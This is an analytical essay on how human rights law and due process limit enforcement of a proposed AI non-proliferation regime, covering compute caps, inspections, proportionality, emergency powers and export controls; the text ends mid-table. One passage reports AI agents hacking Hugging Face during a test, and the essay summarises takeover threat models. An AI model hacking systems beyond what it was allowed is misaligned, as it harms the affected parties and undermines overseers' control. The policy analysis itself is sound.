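# Human rights and due process limits on enforcing an AI non-proliferation regime

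## What would be enforced, and whose rights are affected

An AI non-proliferation regime is a set of rules, monitoring and penalties meant to keep anyone from developing dangerous AI systems or spreading the means of building them. It is modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, in which a treaty sets limits, inspectors check that states comply, and states that don't comply come under pressure. An AI regime would control computer chips, software and the knowledge of some thousands or tens of thousands of researchers instead of uranium. Most of this is in private hands. Human rights law therefore applies as early as the inspection stage, because an inspector who wants to know what an AI company is doing has to enter its premises, read its code and question its staff.

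The case for an AI non-proliferation regime rests mainly on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks. An AI's behaviour comes from training, in which a computer adjusts billions of numbers until the output improves, rather than from instructions engineers write line by line. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, argue that nobody can therefore set a system's goals directly, and that a system much more capable than its makers could end up killing them. They also list risks that do not require a rogue AI, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and an extreme concentration of power.

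Nobody has measured how likely the worst outcome is, so the available evidence is expert opinion. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad result, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. A court asked to uphold a search or a research ban would have to decide how much weight to give such an estimate.

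Aguirre (2026) recounts in *Statement* that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, hacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face that summer during a test run by OpenAI. (Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI.) In September a UN-backed scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling". Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models around seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so a pause by the United States alone would not gain much time. That is why the recent proposals start from an agreement that includes both countries.

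### Where political will stands

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist. A year later, that is still true of a cap on AI development, but less true of milder steps.

On 21 September 2026 Finland and Norway led *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published. Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The same week, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. In Washington, lawmakers unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders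 unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Trump has signed a much weaker measure, an executive order that lets companies voluntarily submit their frontier models for evaluation (Transformer, *The best AI bill yet may not get far*).

Days after rejecting an international scheme, Trump agreed with Xi Jinping to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for warnings about serious incidents. In the White House's account, both sides adopted Trump's term "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reports the same two commitments but refers only to AI (*Urgent*, 2026). Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. In November, governments and AI companies meeting in Paris pledged to test powerful models for dangerous capabilities and share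 incident warnings (Teige, 2026, *Finland's AI Safety Push*). Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, though neither side explained how (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

No full AI non-proliferation regime exists. The nearest thing in force is export control, which requires a licence to send goods, software or technology to certain places or people. The United States first applied such controls to advanced AI chips bound for China in October 2022 and has revised them repeatedly. The controls keep hardware from particular buyers, but they don't limit what anyone, including American companies, may train. No international body checks how the US government uses them.

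### The proposals

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is an early full draft treaty. It measures the size of a training run by the total FLOP used, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a run must be reported or is forbidden. Miotti proposed a ban above 10^24 FLOP and regulation above 10^21. The ban covered possession and use as well as development, so a company that already had a system above the threshold would have had to switch it off. The draft contains little detail on enforcement. States would promise "appropriate measures", report their own large stocks of chips and negotiate an international agency later.

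The agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, the MIRI draft for short, supplies the missing mechanisms. It lets existing models keep running and focuses its restrictions on new training. Its thresholds work together with a hardware limit measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing speed of a single Nvidia H100 chip, 990 trillion operations per second. Anyone with a cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, roughly $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The right-hand column below divides each threshold by the speed of the largest cluster allowed outside a monitored facility.

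| Training run | Rule in the MIRI draft | Time on 16 H100s at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval | Up to about 7 days |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval by US and Chinese inspectors on site, monitoring | 7 days to 2 years |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, for further training of an existing model | Forbidden | More than about 73 days |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden | More than about 2 years |

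A secret run above the outright ban would thus take at least two years on unmonitored hardware, and longer in practice, since chips rarely run at full speed. But a group with 16 chips could pass the reporting threshold in a week or two. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university lab. The duty to report therefore applies to academics as well as the handful of frontier companies, even where no inspector is present. The outright ban would also cover training runs of a size already carried out, since DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two openly available models from 2025, took about 4×10^24 and 5×10^24 FLOP.

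Capping the hardware would not be enough, because methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. If that continued, a limit of 16 chips would have to drop to one within about two and a half years to give the same assurance, and to the level of home computers a year or two after that. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and consider it morally undesirable to try. They therefore propose restricting research that would move general-purpose AI towards superintelligence, make training much cheaper or defeat the monitoring. The draft makes an uncomfortable trade, protecting the privacy of ordinary computer owners partly by limiting what researchers may study and publish.

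Two bodies would run the agreement. The Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would decide by consensus. It would approve challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a site that one party suspects of a violation. The Coalition Technical Body would track chips, monitor training and maintain the research restrictions, subject to a veto by either Council member. In an emergency, its Director-General could immediately change the thresholds for thirty days.

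Parties may use sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans against a state or company that pursues superintelligence anyway. As a last resort, they may take "protective action", the draft's term for sabotage, seizure or military action against AI development. The Council then reviews whether the force was necessary and proportionate, and it may also arbitrate disputes between parties. The United States and China would in effect be inspectors, judges and possible attackers, roles that would be hard for two governments with rival AI industries to combine.

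Scher and colleagues concede that centralising chips, monitoring training and tracking researchers could all enable authoritarian abuse. They argue that the current AI race carries a greater risk of it, since whoever controlled a superintelligence might hold unrivalled power. They name narrow authority, multilateral control and transparency as likely safeguards, but someone would still have to write the specific rules.

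Scher and colleagues think the restrictions could last for decades. Finke, who starts from a similar cap, surveyed earlier arms control and environmental treaties and found that none set specific criteria for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Finke recommends a five-year term during which a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties cannot agree on them, they can add two years or let the agreement end. Under this proposal, a state could leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, a period based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the coalition may act to ensure that the departing state keeps no capacity to pursue superintelligence. Duration also matters for individuals, because a government can defend a five-year research ban more easily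 than an indefinite one.

### Who enforces against whom

Enforcement between parties rests on consent. By signing, a state agrees to allow inspections, answer another party's inquiry within five days, and accept the penalties in the text. Any complaint it has is about sovereignty, such as inspectors exceeding their mandate or secrets leaking to a rival.

Most everyday enforcement, however, would be by a state against its own companies and residents. A treaty of this kind binds states, so a party needs domestic law, with licences, search powers and criminal offences, to make a cloud company accept inspections or a researcher drop a project. Chip owners and researchers are the most obvious people affected. The privacy of people whose messages or medical records are in training data is also at stake, because the MIRI draft requires a developer to give access to all the training data before a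 monitored run.

Under the MIRI draft, states that do not join the treaty lose access to AI chips and chip manufacturing that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, and they may face sanctions or attack if they try to build superintelligence. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), the main code on how treaties work, provides that a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without its consent, so the coalition would need some other legal ground for acting against that state. Its residents are in the weakest position of anyone affected, because the governments making the decisions are accountable to voters and courts in other countries.

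### Where the legal limits come from

Treaties written after the Second World War limit both how states treat each other and how they treat people. The UN Charter (1945) forbids the threat or use of force, except in self-defence or with Security Council authorisation. It binds every UN member, whether or not that member joins an AI agreement. Two 1966 covenants protect people's rights. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects rights including privacy, expression, liberty and fair trial. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights covers work, education and the right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress, which is especially important here. That covenant also obliges states to respect the freedom needed for scientific research.

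The states that matter most for AI have accepted different parts of this.

| State or territory | Civil and political covenant | Economic, social and cultural covenant | Regional human rights court |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Ratified 1992 | Signed 1977, not ratified | None |
| China | Signed 1998, not ratified | Ratified 2001 | None |
| Britain, France, Germany, Netherlands | Ratified | Ratified | European Court of Human Rights |
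| Japan, South Korea, India | Ratified | Ratified | None |
| Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates | Not a party | Not a party | None |
| Taiwan | In domestic law since 2009 | In domestic law since 2009 | None |

Under the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed but not ratified a treaty must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. This duty is much narrower than a duty to respect each right in the treaty, so neither covenant fully binds both founding members of the Executive Council. Customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow as law, fills part of the gap. It forbids torture everywhere, for example, but its rules on searching a data centre or withholding a paper are much less precise.

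Ratification also has limits. The US Senate declared the civil and political covenant not self-executing, so a researcher cannot normally sue in an American court on the covenant alone. Neither the United States nor China accepts individual complaints to the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the covenant. The covenant obliges each state to respect the rights of people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The United States holds that both conditions must be met, while the Committee considers either one sufficient. Under the US interpretation, the covenant would not restrain a US operation against a laboratory abroad.

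Many people therefore depend on national law for protection. The US Constitution restricts searches, censorship and the taking of property, and in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) a plurality of the Supreme Court concluded that no treaty can free the government from constitutional limits. China's constitution also promises free speech and private correspondence, but Chinese courts cannot strike down a statute for violating it. As a result, the same inspection could face a serious court challenge in California but almost none in Shenzhen.

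Companies have less consistent legal protection than people. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects individuals, so a chip maker cannot bring a complaint under it in its own name. The European Convention on Human Rights does protect company property. This gives a firm such as ASML, the Dutch company whose machines are needed to make most AI chips, a route to the European Court of Human Rights that a firm in Abu Dhabi lacks. American courts also apply many constitutional guarantees to corporations.

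The Coalition Technical Body would fall outside all of these treaties, because international organisations generally do not ratify them. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights held that governments cannot escape their human rights duties by transferring powers to an international organisation. That ruling would still apply to Germany or the Netherlands if they joined the coalition, but it does not bind the United States or China.

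## The legal test for limiting a right, and how extinction risk strains it

A government can restrict most of the rights that a covenant or constitution protects. Police can search homes with a warrant, for example, and health authorities can close restaurants during an epidemic. But the government must justify the restriction, and lawyers have a fairly settled test for whether the justification is good enough.

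A few rights cannot be limited for any reason. The ban on torture is the clearest case. In General Comment 20 (1992), the UN Human Rights Committee wrote that the ban "allows of no limitation" and that no emergency suspends it. Even if police were sure that a detained engineer knew the location of a secret training run, they could not legally torture the engineer to find out. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights bans slavery just as absolutely, along with criminal punishment for acts that were legal at the time.

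Enforcement mostly affects rights that governments may limit, such as privacy, free expression, freedom of movement and the choice of work. A government may sometimes stop a researcher from publishing, but it may never punish anyone for a private opinion about AI. Governments cannot suspend the right to life even in an emergency, though the covenant forbids only "arbitrary" killing and so can allow force in self-defence.

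### The proportionality test

A limit on a right must have a basis in law, serve a legitimate aim, be necessary, and do no more harm than its benefit justifies. The most detailed guide to this test is the UN Economic and Social Council's *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985), drafted by a group of international lawyers. Neither the principles nor the Human Rights Committee's general comments bind states, though lawyers treat the comments as authoritative readings of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

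Suppose a country joins an AI agreement and passes a law that lets inspectors read the internal messages of everyone at a company with a large AI cluster.

The government first needs a national law that applies generally, is already in force, is clear and accessible, and includes safeguards against abuse. A treaty clause or a decision of the Executive Council would not normally meet that standard by itself. So if the Director-General of the Coalition Technical Body lowered a compute threshold overnight, a government would have to give the new threshold legal force at home before penalising anyone for exceeding it.

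A limit on a right must have an aim that the covenant recognises. A drafter would do well to rely on public safety, which covers danger to people's lives and bodies and serious damage to property. National security fits much less well when an AI system escapes its developer's control by accident, because the Siracusa Principles confine it to protecting a nation's existence, territory or political independence "against force or threat of force". The government must then stick to its chosen aim. Inspectors who read messages to learn a competitor's product plans would be acting unlawfully even if the law itself were sound.

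The message-reading law would probably fail the necessity test. The government bears the burden of proof throughout, and here it must show, on objective grounds, that it is responding to a pressing need and that nothing less restrictive would achieve the purpose. If it could detect a forbidden training run just as well from chip logs and power records, it could not justify reading everyone's messages. It would have a much stronger case for reading the messages of three engineers after the logs showed something odd.

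Even a necessary measure can do too much damage to a right, so the last step of the test is to weigh that damage against the measure's benefit. No limit may destroy the essence of the right. Anyone affected must also be able to challenge the limit and obtain a remedy for abuse.

The two founding members of the Executive Council would apply somewhat different tests. American courts apply "strict scrutiny" to the most serious restrictions on constitutional rights, which requires the government to show that it has a compelling interest and that the measure is narrowly tailored. The covenant that binds China, on economic, social and cultural rights, allows limits on the right to work or to share in scientific progress only if they are set by law, are compatible with the nature of the right and serve only "the general welfare in a democratic society".

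### Emergency powers

A government that cannot pass the ordinary test may declare an emergency instead. Article 4 of the civil and political covenant permits derogation, a formal and temporary suspension of some rights. The state must officially proclaim an emergency that "threatens the life of the nation". It must immediately tell the other parties, through the UN Secretary-General, which rights it is suspending and why. Each measure may go only as far as the situation strictly requires in severity, duration and area. No measure may breach the state's other international obligations or discriminate solely on grounds such as race, language, religion or social origin.

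Even in an emergency, a state may not suspend the rights to life, to recognition as a person before the law, or to freedom of thought, conscience and religion. The bans on torture, slavery, imprisonment for contractual debt and retroactive punishment also stay in force. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 29, States of Emergency* (2001) adds bans on hostage-taking and secret detention, and protects the core of a fair trial, including the presumption of innocence. Detainees must still be able to ask a court to rule without delay on whether their detention is lawful. Under the Siracusa Principles, the state may not detain anyone indefinitely or cut a detainee off from family and lawyers for more than a few days.

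Derogation is suited to a crisis that will pass. The Human Rights Committee says it must be "exceptional and temporary" and that the government's main objective must be a return to normal. A halt lasting decades would be hard to call temporary. The Siracusa Principles also require an actual or imminent danger and rule out measures based merely on "an apprehension of potential danger". A superintelligence that nobody has built yet looks like only a potential danger, although that argument weakens as AI advances.

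The European Court of Human Rights has been more flexible. After the attacks of September 2001, Britain derogated from the European Convention, which has a similar clause, so it could detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. In *A. and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009), the Court accepted that there was an emergency. It reasoned that a state need not wait for disaster and that an emergency can last many years, as in Northern Ireland. Britain still lost, because it had detained only foreigners when British suspects posed a similar threat. An AI regime that detained or excluded researchers by nationality would face the same objection.

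Derogation is of little use to a standing regime. The Human Rights Committee thinks ordinary limits on rights are generally enough even in a natural catastrophe or a major industrial accident. Derogation makes more sense in an emergency such as the discovery of a secret training run days from completion, when police might need to seal a site and hold people briefly. The MIRI draft's thirty-day emergency changes to the thresholds are about the right length. But only states can derogate, so each government would have to proclaim its own emergency and notify the UN.

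### The duty to protect life

Supporters of enforcement can also argue from human rights. Article 6 of the civil and political covenant requires states to protect life by law. According to the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36*, adopted in 2018, this duty covers all reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including those from private companies, and a state can violate it even if nobody dies. The duty also covers activities on a state's territory that have a direct and reasonably foreseeable effect on the lives of people abroad. On that reading, the United States would owe people in Nairobi some protection from what a laboratory in San Francisco builds, though the US government disputes that the covenant applies so broadly.

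In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) make the fullest argument that this duty already obliges states to regulate AI. They combine it with the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying action against serious or irreversible harm. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) likewise conclude that people have a right to government protection from catastrophic harm by AI.

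The argument's weak point is extending precaution from pollution to AI. The Human Rights Committee endorsed precaution in a paragraph about the environment. As Druzin and colleagues acknowledge, a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general international law. In 2010 the International Court of Justice refused to read it as shifting the burden of proof onto whoever proposes the risky activity. If precaution did shift the burden, AI companies would have to prove their systems safe before releasing them, which Druzin and colleagues favour.

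A government might also justify limits by comparing AI to weapons. Cooper and Zacher (2025), in *Human Rights Law Can Solve a Key Non-Proliferation Loophole*, point to a passage in which the Committee calls on states to take "all necessary measures" to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. They think the passage could make even the development of nuclear weapons a human rights violation. But it concerns weapons that kill indiscriminately, and most AI models are civilian products, so a government would have to show that a particular system was comparable.

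Even if the duty applies in full, courts generally let states choose how to meet it, and Druzin and colleagues leave open what form regulation should take. A state that ignored the risk might well be in breach, but a court probably wouldn't interpret Article 6 as requiring a decades-long halt. A duty to protect some people also doesn't suspend the rights of others. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court held that police must act on a "real and immediate risk" to someone's life while still respecting due process and privacy.

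### Eighty million expected lives

Weighing a right against a harm becomes difficult when the harm is human extinction. Assume a world population of 8 billion and a measure that lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point. The measure would save an expected 0.01 × 8 billion, or 80 million, lives, not counting people not yet born. Reading the messages of 50,000 AI researchers looks trivial by comparison, and so does jailing them, since that would save 1,600 expected lives for each person jailed. Even lowering the chance by a thousandth of a percentage point would save 80,000 expected lives.

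Scher and colleagues similarly argue that a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. They note that societies impose strict safety rules on the nuclear industry for risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. This is a good argument for taking the danger seriously, but it doesn't help decide which intrusions to allow. On these figures, almost any intrusion would pass a proportionality test, so the test would offer little protection.

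American law has tried something close to this arithmetic. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of eleven Communist Party leaders for conspiring to advocate the violent overthrow of the government. The leading opinion weighed the gravity of the evil, discounted by its improbability, against the invasion of free speech. Since a revolution would be very grave, its remoteness hardly mattered. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Court protected such advocacy unless it is directed to inciting imminent lawless action and likely to produce it. This replaced a sliding scale with a fixed requirement, presumably because the sliding scale made it too easy to justify restricting speech.

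Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem "Pascal's mugging", a term coined by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) describes it as a flood of hypotheses with tiny probabilities and enormous stakes that threatens rational decision-making. The label is unfair to the overall case for AI regulation if the risk really is around 10%, but it fits better when an official defends one more intrusive power by arguing that it might reduce the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point.

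### How courts have treated uncertain dangers

In past cases involving grave but uncertain threats, judges have tended to accept the government's account of the danger and closely examine the measure taken in response. They have rarely calculated expected values.

Courts have expected governments to consider milder measures even against deadly diseases. In *Enhorn v. Sweden* (2005), the European Court heard the case of a man with HIV whom Sweden had kept under isolation orders for almost seven years, including about a year and a half in detention. Nobody disputed that the virus was deadly, but Sweden lost because it had not shown that it had tried milder measures first. In 2020 the US Supreme Court blocked New York's Covid-19 limits of 10 or 25 people at religious services in the worst-hit areas. The majority pointed to a milder rule that would tie attendance to the size of the building.

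Governments can more easily justify restricting trade on the basis of an uncertain risk. During the "mad cow" crisis, the EU's top court upheld a ban on British beef exports before scientists had settled how dangerous the meat was. It held that authorities may act without waiting for the "reality and seriousness" of a risk to become fully apparent. Druzin and colleagues cite a similar WTO ruling in a dispute over asbestos. The appeal judges decided that a government may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion if it is "qualified and respected". Many AI researchers who warn of extinction would meet that standard. An export ban on chips therefore looks easier to defend than a search of someone's home.

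Courts have ruled both for and against governments in terrorism cases. Britain lost in *A. and Others*, but in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) the US Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving expert advice to listed terrorist groups, even advice on settling disputes peacefully. The Court deferred to the government's prediction that such help would indirectly support violence. A US government defending AI research restrictions would surely cite this case.

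Pollution and climate cases mostly concern states that did too little. In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (European Court of Human Rights, *Judgment concerning Italy*, 2025), Italy had failed for decades to deal with illegal dumping and burning of toxic waste around Naples, in an area with 2.9 million residents. Heri (2025) explains in *Vindicating the ECtHR's Role in Environmental Matters* that the residents did not have to prove that the waste had caused their own illnesses. A "sufficiently serious, genuine and ascertainable" risk to life was enough. The Court treated assessing the problem as Italy's primary duty and managing the risk as the next step.

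That ruling gives the case for AI regulation limited support. Commissions of inquiry had documented the dumping and rising cancer rates since the 1990s, so toxic waste was known to harm people and the doubt was about who would fall ill. Experts disagree about whether superintelligence poses a danger at all. Courts have also been more cautious about more distant threats. In the 2024 *KlimaSeniorinnen* case, the European Court faulted Switzerland's climate policy under the right to private and family life but left the right to life undecided. Heri regards this as deference on a politically sensitive subject. In *Billy v. Australia* (2022), the Human Rights Committee considered the threat that rising seas posed to islanders over the next 10 to 15 years. Most members found no violation of the right to life because Australia still had time to protect the islanders.

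### How much weight the estimates can bear

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects experts' guesses at the risk of extinction, which range from 0% to almost 100%. The right-hand column below shows what share of the risk a measure would have to remove to achieve the one-point cut assumed above.

| Who | Estimated chance of extinction | Share a measure must remove |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | 0% | Impossible |
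| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, March 2026 | 5% by 2100, from any cause | One fifth |
| Scher and colleagues' working figure | 10% | One tenth |
| Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano, AI researchers | About 50% | One fiftieth |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy, AI theorists | Almost 100% | About one hundredth |

To reduce extinction risk by one percentage point, a single measure would have to prevent a fifth of the total risk in the Metaculus figure, which includes risk from pandemics and nuclear war.

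Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not use such numbers at all. They think that expressing speculation as a percentage gives it false authority. They add that governments have to set priorities and sensibly don't worry much about alien invasions. Hickman (2024), who works for Metaculus, replies in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities at least let others keep track of who forecasts AI progress well. That is true of forecasts for next year, but nobody will be able to score an extinction forecast for 2100 in time to use the result.

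*Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks how much individual liberty people should give up because of these forecasts, and would dismiss long-range, low-confidence ones. That seems too strong, since even Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar and well-known critic of the precautionary principle, accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Druzin and colleagues report that he would then have regulators choose the least costly means of achieving that margin.

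A court can ask whether qualified and respected experts take the danger seriously, which they do, and then require ordinary evidence about the measure before it. It does not have to choose a number from the table. Under this approach, a government could act against the risk despite the experts who doubt it, but their doubts would keep it from answering every objection by citing 80 million lives.

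### Keeping the test meaningful

Drafters should write a specific, measurable aim into the law, such as detecting any training run above 10^24 FLOP within a month. A court can then compare methods and reject a harsher one when a milder one would also achieve the aim. If the aim is instead to minimise the risk of extinction, every extra intrusion helps a little, so no milder alternative is ever quite as good.

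They can also test whether a power works. Inspectors could stage hidden training runs, then have one team search for them using only chip logs and another using both chip logs and staff messages. If both teams find the same runs, the government has little reason to read the messages. Such trials would not measure the probability of extinction, but they would give judges test results to examine instead of a guess about the measure's effect.

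Restrictions may also backfire, for example by driving research into secret laboratories. If a measure has a 60% chance of lowering extinction risk by one percentage point and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected saving drops from 80 million lives to 16 million, and at even odds it is zero. A government that justifies a measure by the enormous stakes should therefore have to show why the measure is more likely to help than to harm.

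Absolute rights, such as the right not to be tortured, cannot be limited, no matter how much harm that might prevent. A critic may object that it would be absurd to let everyone die rather than torture one person. Defenders of the ban on torture answer that real officials never face such a clear choice. The suspect may know nothing, the officials may have misjudged the threat, and they have good reasons to exaggerate both the threat and what the suspect knows. An absolute rule has to restrain officials especially when they are convinced that the world is at stake.

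For everything else, it helps if a restriction is easy to undo. Alexander and Simon point out that the law already has many rules for reversible restrictions on liberty in the name of public safety, such as quarantine and pre-trial detention. Sealing a cluster of chips is easier to justify than destroying it, because the owner can get it back if the suspicion proves wrong. An expiry date makes a whole law easier to undo. Under the five-year term that Finke proposes, a government that wanted to keep its research ban would have to defend it again, with five years of evidence about what the ban had prevented and whom it had hurt.

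## Getting states' consent and sharing the burden fairly

An AI agreement cannot bind a state that does not join, unless that state expressly accepts a duty in writing. This matters more for AI than for most subjects, since one country with enough chips could undo everyone else's restraint. Finke plans for holdouts, assuming the NATO members and China sign while some states with a smaller but "non-negligible" ability to build frontier AI do not.

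A coalition can persuade, pay or pressure a state to sign a treaty, but it cannot force it to. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if a state joined because of an unlawful threat of force. The MIRI draft comes close to such a threat. In their notes, Scher and colleagues count the ability to own and make chips "without a protective response from other states" as an incentive to join. A protective response could mean sabotage or air strikes. The UN Charter already forbids attacking a country merely for owning chips, so the coalition would be offering states a protection they already have. A drafter should drop this incentive and rely on real benefits.

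### Incentives and trade conditions

The main benefit of joining is access to chips. Under the MIRI draft, the Coalition Technical Body would normally approve sales of AI chips to parties and refuse sales to non-parties. Parties would need its permission to sell even ordinary phone and laptop processors to non-parties, because the rule covers any chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better. Non-parties could still rent monitored AI chips over the internet, though Scher and colleagues mention banning this as a further option.

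The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is a gentler model. Its parties banned trade in those chemicals with non-members but exempted any non-member that kept to the limits. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, and since 1991 a fund financed by richer countries has helped cover their costs. Every UN member has joined. Parties to an AI agreement could copy the exemption by selling chips to any country that accepts the cap and the inspectors, whether or not it signs.

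Trade conditions must also comply with World Trade Organization law, which generally forbids members from banning exports or favouring one member over another. An exception for essential security interests names nuclear materials and arms, but a ban on chips for civilian AI would probably have to rely on the clause about "war or other emergency in international relations". In a 2019 dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel held that it could check whether such an emergency existed. The United States maintains that each government decides this for itself. The WTO's appeals body has not functioned since 2019, so a non-party that won its case might never get a final ruling.

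### Legislation by the Security Council

The UN Security Council can bind a state that has signed no treaty except the UN Charter. In Resolution 1540 (2004), it ordered every UN member to outlaw the acquisition of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by non-state actors and to control the materials for making them. Critics called the resolution legislation because it set general rules for every country with no end date, whereas most Council decisions deal with a particular conflict.

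Pakistan, then an elected member of the Council, argued that a body of fifteen states was not representative enough to legislate for the world. India said it would not accept outside rules on matters that were for its parliament to decide. Both countries had nuclear weapons and had refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), so they had their own reasons for opposing Council rules on the subject. Their objection is still a good one, because only the five permanent members can veto a rule that would inconvenience them. Pakistan nevertheless voted for the resolution, which passed unanimously.

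An AI version of Resolution 1540 would need nine Security Council votes and no veto, so Russia, Britain or France could block it even if the United States and China agreed. Copying the wording of 1540 would also exclude any AI laboratory with a government licence, because the resolution defines a non-state actor as someone acting without a state's lawful authority. To close this gap, the Council would have to legislate for governments' own AI projects, which would provoke much stronger objections. States might accept the new resolution more readily if it expired after a few years and paid for the lawyers and inspectors that small countries lack.

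### Controls that reach abroad

A powerful state can bypass the treaty and the Security Council by regulating its own exports. The United States did so on 19 November 2026 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Anyone in any country now needs an American licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already supply such customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

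Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is about 760 H100s by the MIRI draft's conversion rate, or 47 times the largest cluster the draft would leave unmonitored. The rule has no exception for foreign-made equipment that contains only a small share of American parts.

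A second part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller files reports. A Malaysian-owned data centre in Malaysia would therefore need a licence under this part, while an American-owned one next door would not. The Bureau also threatens countries that "tolerate evasion" with consequences such as import restrictions.

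International law clearly allows a state to control what leaves its own territory, but its right to control goods after they have been sold abroad is much more contested. In 1982 the United States banned European firms from using American technology on a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community called the ban unlawful, Britain ordered its companies to ignore it, and President Reagan lifted it within months.

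Malaysia has less room to resist. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that the country has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, and that the day before the rule took effect, its trade minister told operators to comply. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government was still asking Washington for clarification that same day and planned to notify 117 approved projects once it had official word of the requirements. On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American firms but rejected limits on other foreign investors. He voiced concern about the restrictions but said Malaysia must consider American investment in its semiconductor industry, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip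 export rule for American firms* (2026).

Malaysia responded quickly to the rule but had no vote on it. The public can comment only until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect. The United States can also change its policy without other countries' agreement. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes how, in January 2026, the United States moved some chip sales to China itself from presumed denial to case-by-case review. A country that reorganises an industry around another government's rule has to pay to adapt again whenever that government revises it.

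### A council of two

The UN Charter is based on the sovereign equality of states, which means they have the same legal standing. But states may agree to unequal powers, as they do in the International Monetary Fund, where rich members have more votes. The MIRI draft is not unlawful just because its Executive Council would begin with two governments that represent about a fifth of the world's people. Their veto is easier to defend than some of their other privileges, because neither would probably join without it and the draft makes Council members pay the regular budget.

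Under the MIRI draft, challenge inspections require the Council's consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own sites, which no other party could do. The Chemical Weapons Convention handles this better, because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. The MIRI draft also gives the two founders everything the Technical Body collects, unfiltered. Information about a Brazilian company's chips would go to both the United States and China, even if Brazil had no access to theirs.

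The draft allows lighter physical checks at sites that are sensitive for national security. Any party could ask for this treatment, but the United States and China have the most such AI facilities, and each could veto the Technical Body's decision to grant it to another party. Published criteria that apply equally to an Indian and an American military site would remove most of the unfairness.

The power to amend the agreement is the hardest privilege to justify.

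| Agreement | Who must agree to a change | What an objecting state can do |
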